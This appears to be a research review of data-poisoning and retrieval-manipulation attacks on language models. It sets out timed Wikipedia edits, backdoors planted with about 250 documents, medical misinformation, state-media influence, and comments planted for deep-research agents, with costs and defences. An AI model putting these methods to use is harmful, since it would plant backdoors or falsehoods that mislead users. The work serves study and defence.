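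Other developers have changed their methods in ways that make the attack harder, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 103.8 million images, 62% of them from LAION and COYO. Its developers distribute the image files rather than links, so buying a domain now would not affect anyone who downloads the set. If a planted picture was already there when they collected the images, though, every user would get it. Their minimum standards for size and visual appeal removed about 97% of the LAION and COYO images. They then removed near-duplicates, which would have reduced the 1,000 identical pictures in Carlini and colleagues' test to one.

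They also had AI models write new captions from the pictures. The attack in that test depends on a false pairing, such as an unrelated picture with a caption about apples. A new caption would describe the planted picture correctly, so the attack would probably fail if the developer trained only on new captions. According to Oh and colleagues, rewriting captions is now standard for image generators. But their own release includes captions without pictures, so anyone training on it has to download the images again from the old addresses. If a domain buyer has swapped a picture in the meantime, the new caption would describe the original picture instead of the replacement.

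### Editing Wikipedia before the snapshot

Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot doesn't require buying anything, but the attacker has to time the edit well. At the time of the study, the English edition took nearly a day to copy. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article copied ten hours into one snapshot would be copied about ten hours into the next.

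Carlini and colleagues used the public edit history to work out when articles were copied into past snapshots. Each article was copied after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't, and edits to neighbouring articles narrow that window. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within 30 minutes of the copying times they later worked out in the same way. Those times were uncertain by about half an hour, so the researchers assume that an attacker could predict when an article will be copied to within an hour.

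They then measured how long bad edits last. Because they thought it would be unethical to make their own, they instead searched 18 months of edit history for comments that mark a reversal, and assumed that each one undid the edit just before it. Half of the reversals came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day.

Their estimate combines the two measurements:

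A(a) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − pᵢ) × mᵢ

Here N is the number of articles, and a is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted copying time. The term mᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes before the copy and 0 otherwise. The term pᵢ is the chance that somebody undoes the edit before the copy. An earlier edit is less likely to miss the copy but gives editors more time to react. The researchers tried many values of a, and the best gave A = 0.065, or 6.5%.

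That is much lower than the 32% of reversals that take more than an hour, because the formula is conservative. It counts an edit as successful only if it is made before the earliest time the article could have been copied and survives until the latest. It also allows only one attempt per article. And since the timings come only from edits that somebody undid, it assumes that editors eventually catch everything, which understates the chance that a plausible falsehood nobody notices will be copied.

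The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and found higher success rates than in English for 22 of them. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when a page will be copied. Datasets for languages other than English also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

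Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach these rates across a whole edition. The 6.5% is an average over all articles, so an attacker would have to edit every article to alter 6.5% of them in the snapshot. This would take about 12 edits a second for a full day for each million articles. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans the addresses of those who misbehave. It is more useful to read the figure as the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds, which is about one in 15. An attacker would need roughly 3,850 edits to get 250 altered articles into a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues don't give a price per edit, although some people do sell edits.

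### Delaying the snapshot

Wikipedia could defend itself by copying articles in random order. The attacker would then have to keep an edit in place for the whole copying period. If copying took 24 hours and editors caught vandalism after 2.5 hours on average, the researchers calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles.

A more thorough defence is to copy the articles, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors have made in the meantime before publishing the snapshot. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the share of bad edits that editors miss from 50% to 10%. Unlike hashes, this loses no good data. The drawbacks are the delay and the work of deciding whose corrections to trust, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text. Neither defence helps much with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look correct to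 a human reader.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. The snapshots have since changed, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia (2026) decided on 12 January to publish them only once a month, and the run due on 20 January never started. It also introduced a new export system and recommended it to users as more stable. The discussion of the change doesn't mention poisoning.

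The monthly schedule gives an attacker half as many chances each year, but a false sentence that gets through now stays in the latest snapshot for longer. The 6.5% estimate may also be out of date, because the new system draws on a table of current articles that Wikimedia updates daily. An attack's success probably depends on when the edit enters that table, and nobody seems to have measured how predictable that timing is. However, the old system still produces the file of current articles, and the original method may still work on it.

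Developers still train on copies of Wikipedia. A multilingual dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, takes its text from files that Wikimedia generated for its search engine on 28 June 2026. Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots, which are separate from these files, so their timing results don't cover the files.

Wikipedia makes up a much smaller part of the training data for large language models than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. Altering 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of all documents in the corpus.

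They argue that comment sections give an attacker access to more of the training data. In a simulation, they inserted text into stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. They estimate that an attempt on a randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so planting 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. Most attempts fail because only 3.4% of the pages have comments. On pages that do, about 4% of planted comments survive, not far below the 6.5% for a well-timed Wikipedia edit. The 4% counts comments that have passed the developer's filters, while the 6.5% counts edits that have only reached the Wikipedia snapshot.

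## How many planted documents change a trained model

Besides the price of planting one document, an attacker needs to know how many to plant. Researchers used to express this number as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the data, or a billion tokens for every trillion the developer collects. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens, 100 million of which were poisoned.

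The researchers tested four attacks, three of them backdoors. One made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat the text of its prompt, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to bias the model's answers, for example towards one printer brand or the false claim that California is larger than Texas. After they fine-tuned every model to act as a helpful chatbot, all the attacks except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor also persisted when only 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned.

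If attackers need to plant a fixed share of the training data, larger models are safer because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. At a share of 0.1%, an attacker would then have to plant 12 million tokens to poison a model with 600 million parameters, and 260 million to poison one with 13 billion. Zhang, Rando and colleagues considered 0.1% achievable because altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would have changed about 0.27% of the corpus they used. The same edits would change about 0.004% of Dolma 3. Their experiment couldn't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of documents, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

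### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They repeated each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They ran each version with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

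Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. The researchers tested whether a model had learned to produce gibberish after the trigger by having it continue 300 test passages with and without the phrase and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 100 means roughly that the average token had a 1% chance of coming next. An increase of 50 was enough to make the output noticeably worse.

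With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed on all of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training set, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length, more than 600 times as many.

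The minimum number of poisoned documents needed is probably below 250. Charts from Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed between 150 and 250. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text they are trained on. But doubling the clean text for a model of the same size also made little difference, probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

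The researchers checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy its developers had saved halfway through training. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The examples were less effective when many were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. Documents planted on the web would rarely be bunched together like this.

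The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They fitted a formula to the results:

Success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number that are poisoned. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

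The number also depends on settings that an outsider can't see. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they varied the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. At a learning rate 16 times lower, it took 90.

### What later training removes

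A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not work in the finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues trained some of the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor slowly weakened. In one of these tests the model also became less likely to respond to phrases that resembled the trigger, which helps the attacker because people are less likely to set off the backdoor by accident and discover it.

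Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour weakened it much faster. The researchers showed the models German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

Developers can only train away behaviour they expect. Safety training routinely covers harmful requests, which may be why the backdoor that made models comply with them disappeared in the experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, while the gibberish and the product preferences remained. Developers have no obvious reason to train a chatbot not to prefer a particular printer.

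Model size may also matter. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors in a Claude model survived standard safety training, particularly in larger versions. However, Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data.

Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not show a backdoor planted in pretraining surviving realistic safety training. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. It defends publishing the results by arguing that attackers have to choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. This order helps developers only if they look for the planted documents, which make up less than two millionths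 of the data.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Training on clean data after the poisoned data weakens a backdoor, but mixing the two together can strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of Qwen3-8B had written the lists after being told to answer only in German, and every request for a list included the same user name. The lists contained no German, but a model can learn behaviors from the output of another copy of itself even when the output doesn't show them.

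After training on these poisoned lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on both kinds of list, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question included the special name, and never otherwise. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

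Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples lead the model to link the behaviour to the name instead of the task. If every example combines the same task with the same name, the model can't distinguish their effects and tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples include the task without the name, so the model can learn that the task isn't responsible.

The number lists work only if the attacker has a copy of the model the victim will train. In a second experiment that didn't require a copy, the researchers used 600 examples in which the model called birds by outdated names, which can lead it to adopt a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the share of answers in that persona from 8.1% to 71.9% when the trigger name was present. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar test on another model, Gemma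 3 4B, using 100 instead of 600 left the share at 7.7%.

These were fine-tuning experiments on small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. A web corpus already contains clean text of almost every kind, so attackers may not need to add clean examples themselves. The finding is a bigger problem for developers who test a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone, because the data may look harmless until they mix it with their other training data.

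### Changing ordinary answers

A backdoor is of little use for spreading a false claim to the public, because ordinary users don't type the trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation that needed no trigger. They replaced some of the text in The Pile, a public training corpus, with false articles written by GPT-3.5. These articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens for their first models. TechSpot reports that these models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the articles didn't target.

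The team then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The model had 4 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, a million of which were vaccine misinformation. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the researchers as saying that the misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles, cost $5 to generate and "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

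That probably means 4.8 percentage points. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of this model's answers contained incorrect information. If the increase were relative, it would be only about a third of a percentage point, too small to detect in the hundreds of passages the researchers reviewed. If it was 4.8 points, the attack made about one answer in 20 harmful. The attack is far less reliable than a backdoor, but it can affect anyone who asks about vaccines.

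The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. The researchers tried three simple remedies: telling the model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuning a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. In the supplement, the researchers acknowledge that the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a finished chatbot might respond better. They argue that such training doesn't eliminate hallucinations (invented statements) in other models. This is a weak answer, because a model could stop repeating a planted claim and still invent others.

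Better evidence comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, whose planted false facts and product preferences did survive chatbot training. If they divided their 100 million poisoned tokens evenly among 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, each claim received about a million tokens, as many as in the vaccine attack, which used a corpus of about the same size. They counted a success whenever the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, so some successes may not have changed what users would see.

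Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They keep the planted share of training tokens at 0.001%, so a corpus 20 times as large requires 20 times as many articles.

This assumption makes sense for a subject like vaccines. A larger crawl contains more accurate text about vaccines, which pulls the model away from the false claim, so the attacker has to plant more articles to have the same effect. Ordinary text doesn't counteract a backdoor trigger in this way. But the researchers didn't test the assumption by planting the same number of articles in corpora of different sizes, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors.

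If competition from accurate text is the reason, the result depends on the attacker's share of the text about the subject, rather than of the whole corpus. According to the supplement, depression and strokes are among the most common medical topics in The Pile, while the names of particular drugs are among the rarest. Planting a false claim about an obscure drug should therefore take far fewer articles than planting one about strokes. A product that hardly anyone has written about is a data void in the training data too, and a few pages might be enough to change what the model says about it, however large the corpus is.

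### The bill for 20 trillion tokens

Public web text alone comes close to 20 trillion tokens. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, an open collection of filtered web pages, has more than 15 trillion tokens of English. The table applies each rule to a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, using the vaccine study's price of $5 per million tokens. The first two rows assume 500 tokens per article, as in that study.

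| What the attacker needs | Tokens | Documents | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the corpus | 20 billion | 40 million | $100,000 |
| 0.001% of the corpus | 200 million | 400,000 | $1,000 |
| 250 documents | 420,000 | 250 | $2 |

The last row extends the fixed-count rule to a corpus 77 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues tested. Even if the attack needed ten times as many documents, writing them would cost about $20. Planting a false claim about a well-covered subject would cost about $1,000, which many companies could afford. A government could afford to plant even the 0.1% that researchers once assumed was necessary.

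None of these experiments measured placement costs, because the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. An attacker would have to get them there through a route such as expired domains or web comments. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 4% of planted comments got through, so an attacker would have to post 6,250 to place 250, and 10 million to place 400,000. At 10 cents per comment, that would cost $625 and $1 million, or hundreds of times the cost of writing. The $1 million figure is probably too low, since comments are usually shorter than 500 tokens.

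The 4% rate may be too high for gibberish. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect filters for unpredictable text to catch some gibberish documents, but they think product comparisons in plain English would usually get through. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence that a small, fixed number of documents is enough, may therefore be one of the easiest to filter out.

### How much government text gets through

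Government news outlets provide real evidence of what gets through filtering. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for pages from state media, which they define broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries, all of which had passed the collections' quality filters and duplicate checks. Nobody counted how many articles the outlets had published, so the share that got through is unknown. An established news site may also get through more easily than a page from an unknown attacker.

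The duplicate checks compare pages within each crawl but not between crawls. Only 58 million of the 118 million articles are distinct, so each appears about twice on average. A planted page that stays online could also enter the corpus several times without any further writing. It is unclear whether repeated copies work as well as separate documents, because each poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' main experiment had its own random text.

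State media made up 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but the share of these state media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets blocked crawlers, which cut their pages several-fold, while controlled outlets' pages fell far less. These figures use 2025 judgements of who controls each outlet for every year. With the 2022 judgements, the share rises from 33% to 82%. If influence depends on an attacker's share of the text about a subject, publishers who block crawlers make manipulation cheaper by reducing the amount of reliable text.

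Influencing a model should also be cheaper in languages with little web text. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in the multilingual collection, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data, paying special attention to Russian-language text on subjects where the law suppresses opposing views.

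### From state media to answers

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media content from training data to chatbot answers. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, with text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. An outlet can therefore supply a small share of a corpus but a much larger share of its text on particular subjects.

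By contrast, Li and colleagues found that state media made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in their collection. They counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while matching by phrase also finds articles reprinted on other sites. The two teams used different corpora, but the gap suggests that reprinting puts a lot of state media text into training data at no cost to the original publisher.

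Waight and colleagues then continued training Llama 2 13B on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The 6,400 figure isn't comparable with the 250 documents needed for a backdoor, because the state media was added after the original training rather than mixed into it. Timing can matter a great deal. In a fine-tuning test by Souly and colleagues, later clean examples mostly erased the effect of poisoned examples placed at the very start.

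The researchers could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they gave the models the first half of distinctive state media phrases. The models completed 3–10% of them, which suggests that they had seen the text in training. Bilingual judges also compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the study, the judges found the Chinese answers more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the Chinese answers were more favourable to those countries only 52.8% of the time, so the models weren't simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

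Part of the difference may come from what ordinary people write under censorship, rather than from state media. The researchers also compared 37 countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, but that result is a correlation and could likewise reflect either state media or censored writing.

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated them with current models, which all still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. The current models also completed state media phrases far more often than the older ones did. They completed more phrases from ordinary web text too, so at least part of the increase reflects better memorisation in general.

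Governments didn't need to target AI systems to get this result, because they already pay for news outlets to influence human readers, and crawlers collect the articles for free. A company that wanted the same presence in training data would have to pay for the articles, websites and reprints itself.

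## Experiments on content fetched at question time

Text planted for retrieval has to come up in a search every time somebody asks a question, but it doesn't have to get past a developer's training filters. Researchers can measure each step between the question and the answer, and the results show which steps an attacker can improve cheaply.

### From question to answer

A system with web search usually first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with an address, a title and a snippet (an extract of about 25 words). The system passes the snippets or full pages of some of these results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) describes a simple version that searches once and reads only the snippets. Agentic versions keep searching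 and reading until they can answer, which makes them slower and more expensive.

Planted text can be lost at every step. The search engine may not return the page, or the snippet may quote a different part of it. The site may block the system from opening the page, as Reddit does with simple download requests. The system may cut off a long page before it reaches the planted passage. According to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), the way a system extracts text from a page's code also affects which text reaches the model. The model may also read the planted text and leave it out of the answer.

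Rewording a snippet doesn't always get it chosen as a source. Smirnov trained a small language model to rewrite shopping snippets so that an AI overview would cite them. This worked when GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 nano chose the sources, but not when GPT-5 mini did. GPT-5 mini gave more weight to the web address, which the rewriter couldn't change. The training also failed until the rewriter could see the competing snippets, so a snippet's success seems to depend on how it compares with them. The tests were small and simplified, with 90 queries and a model that only had to name the three most relevant results.

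### Early experiments that assumed retrieval

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked systems that answer from a closed collection of texts. Such a system converts the question and every text in the collection into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then retrieves the k texts with the highest similarity scores:

Score of text T for question Q = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

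Here f and g are the programs that produce the vectors, and Sim measures how close two vectors are. A planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must then lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues wrote each text in two parts, one for each purpose.

The attack worked best when the planted texts both repeated the question and contained the false information. Texts that only repeated the question took up all the retrieved results but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Texts with only the false information took up about half the results and succeeded 69% of the time. In a collection of 2.7 million texts, with five planted for each question, the combined texts took up 96% of the results and succeeded 97% of the time. In two larger collections, they succeeded 99% and 91% of the time.

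But the system also retrieved five texts, so the model usually saw almost nothing except planted material. The success rate was lower when the system retrieved more texts, and also when an agent could search several times (52% to 72%). *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a later attack that needed only one planted text per question.

These attacks assume that the attacker can write to the collection. Zou and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, and they suggest that editing a few articles would be enough. But at that rate, an attacker would need about 77 well-timed edits to get five into a snapshot, or fewer if one edit carried several of the attacker's texts.

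Research on generative engine optimization (GEO) avoids this assumption, because anyone can edit their own website, but it assumes that the edited page will be retrieved. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, took the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries, rewrote one of the five pages, and gave all five to GPT-3.5. They measured visibility mainly by how much of the answer cited the page, with more weight for sentences near the beginning. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised visibility by up to 40%, and by up to 37% on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine. The rewritten page was always among the five, so the experiment did not test how a page gets into the top five. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed set of pages as the standard way to compare GEO methods.

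In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) made Bing's AI search 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. Their pages told the model directly what to recommend, which is closer to prompt injection than to planting false evidence. They found that when several sellers did this at once, all of them lost visibility. Here too, the researchers studied what happens after the system finds the page.

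### Why the same few pages keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, who studied deep-research agents, did not assume that an attacker could write to a page or that an agent would retrieve it. They ran 176 questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google results and the language model GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, restaurants and how to cancel a cable contract. Most were rewordings of a few originals, so the researchers could see whether different phrasings led to the same pages.

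The systems often retrieved the same page for several questions on a topic. The researchers calculated each page's recurrence, the share of questions on a topic for which a system retrieved it. User-generated content (UGC) made up between 17% and 23% of the pages each system retrieved. STORM retrieved 163 UGC pages for at least two questions on the same topic, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved one video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

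A deep-research agent may run dozens of searches, but they are all about the same subject and usually go to the same search engine. If only a few pages discuss that subject, the engine keeps returning them. Luo and Chen point out in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) that forum threads rank well partly because of the site they are on. In their search results for 225 products and services in China, the top result was user-generated content 52% of the time, about twice the share at any lower rank.

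User-generated pages recur most on topics where people rely on each other's experience. STORM retrieved 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling a cable contract, but only one about weight-loss supplements. Co-STORM and STORM also shared 37 recurring pages, so an edit to one of these pages could reach users of both systems.

### Thirteen words on one page

To simulate an attack without misleading anyone, Zhang and colleagues wrote software that sits between the agent and the search engine. When a search returned the target page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the snippet. If the search didn't return the page, nothing happened. No report mentioned the invented name unless the system had received the planted text, so the overall rate is a simple product:

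Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

The earlier worked example used Co-STORM's rates with one altered page: 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%, which matches the share of reports that named the product. Across the three systems, the invented name appeared in 22–37% of all reports. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of generated reports, but those figures are conditional mention rates.

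| System | Pages altered | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Whole subreddit | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Whole subreddit | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
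| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Whole subreddit | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

In the last test for each system, the software altered every page that came up from a subreddit, a Reddit forum on one subject. In Co-STORM this worked no better than altering three pages, and in OmniThink it worked worse.

The first page yields far more mentions per dollar than later ones. In Co-STORM, it produces 307 mentions per 1,000 questions, while the next two add about 51 each. If a surviving comment costs $20, as in the earlier example, a mention from the first page costs 6.5 cents and one from the second or third costs 39 cents. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore usually get more mentions by targeting another topic with a similar audience than by adding pages to the same one.

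### Exposure sets the cost per topic

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting the planted text to the model, rather than getting the model to use it. The table doesn't obviously support this. In Co-STORM, 39% of runs never received the planted text, but about half of those that did still left out the name. Their argument is stronger for citations, because Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it.

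A better argument for the same conclusion is that an attacker can easily raise the mention rate by adding a sentence, but the extra sentence won't make a search engine return a page that it would otherwise leave out. On the cable questions, lengthening the text from 8 words to 21 raised the conditional mention rate from 15% to 100% in Co-STORM and from 43% to 89% in STORM. OmniThink went from 25% to 50% and did no better with 131 words, because it selects passages by their similarity to the section it is writing before the model sees them. These percentages are rough, since Co-STORM's rate with 13 words was 72% in this test but 41% in the main test on the same topic.

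The cost of attacking a topic therefore depends on how often the systems retrieve the same forum threads. Where the same threads keep coming up, the attacker needs only one comment and no website. None of the three systems ever retrieved the target page for questions about weight-loss supplements, and they hardly ever did for muscle-building supplements. For those topics the cost jumps, because an attacker would have to get their own page to rank in search results. Companies spend more than $80 billion a year on search engine optimization, according to an estimate that Zhang and colleagues cite.

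Results after exposure also varied by topic. Reports named an invented roadside assistance company in 45–100% of exposed runs, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. The researchers suspect that the model treats a new local service as more plausible than an unknown coin. The rate for the vacuum cleaner comparison was below 20%, probably because a question about two named products gives little reason to mention a third. Topics often had only 11 questions, so some of these rates come from a handful of reports.

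### Health supplements and full pages

After a draft of the paper became public, the moderators of a subreddit about medical supplements said people were already planting recommendations there and changed their rules. The researchers then collected 460 questions from supplement forums, mostly about substances that US regulators haven't approved. They chose questions with little reliable evidence behind them and tried to get Co-STORM to suggest a compound that doesn't exist.

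Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the questions and named the fake compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. Zhang and colleagues call these mentions recommendations, though some were weaker. One report said that people disappointed with the original substance had switched to the fake one and had better results, which may be enough to persuade someone deciding what to take.

In the supplement, the conditional mention rate was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main test, while exposure fell from 60.6% to 21.5%. Lower exposure therefore caused almost all of the drop in success. The supplement questions were much more varied than the rewordings in the main test, so they led to the same page less often. The supplement is probably closer to what an attacker would face with real users.

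The main test altered only snippets, because the three systems can't open Reddit threads directly. To see what would happen if they could, the researchers took full threads from an archive and, in three per topic, added about 130 words at the end, where a system that shortens long pages is most likely to lose them. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the systems retrieved, but the conditional mention rate was 52.5% in Co-STORM, 40.6% in STORM and 29.7% in OmniThink. The rest of the thread weakened the attack, as these rates are 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with three altered snippets, even though the planted text was ten times as long.

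### Gemini and OpenAI cite very different sources

The researchers couldn't intercept searches inside commercial products, and they refused to publish false content to test them. Instead, they put the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research and counted the citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini's 5,157 citations and 0.4% of OpenAI's 748, or three citations. Gemini cited one video about cancelling a cable contract in 19 reports.

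This suggests that exposure is partly a design choice. Both products could search much the same web, but OpenAI's hardly ever cited pages that the public can write on. A system can read a page without citing it, though, so OpenAI's exposure may be higher than its citations imply. Gemini also gave about 29 citations per question, compared with four from OpenAI. That difference can't explain the gap in the percentages, but it gives an attacker far more possible targets in a Gemini report.

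### Defences against planted comments

Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest defence, blocking eight UGC sites in Co-STORM, which entirely prevents the attack on those sites. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so it used about 10 sources per report instead of 12.5. An AI judge scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

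Dropping UGC lowered scores by only 0.04 points, a tiny loss, although the paper's abstract says that it "degrades the quality of generated reports". The researchers argue that their scores mainly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the value of first-hand accounts. That is plausible, since a report on cancelling a contract could read just as well without advice from people who have done it. On the evidence so far, though, blocking UGC reduces report quality very little, but it doesn't cover smaller forums and blogs outside the list.

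Another option is to have a language model check each piece of retrieved text. Checking only the user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33–61%. Automatic checks that use less computation did badly. Perplexity filters would tend to remove real people's comments and keep the advertisement, because the planted sentences were slightly more predictable than ordinary forum posts.

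The researchers also tried to detect manipulation in the finished reports by comparing each one with a clean report on the same question. In Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.857, compared with 0.723 between clean reports on different questions within a topic. They conclude that altered reports don't stand out. That is probably right, because only a sentence or two changes, but reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. A fairer baseline would have been the similarity between two clean reports on the same question.

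### What the simulation leaves out

The snippet test's most important assumption is that the search engine will quote the planted words. The researchers added them to the snippet themselves, but a real search engine might quote another comment from the same thread. An agent that can't open the thread would then not see the planted text. The full-page test doesn't rely on this assumption, and its overall mention rates were lower, at 18–31%.

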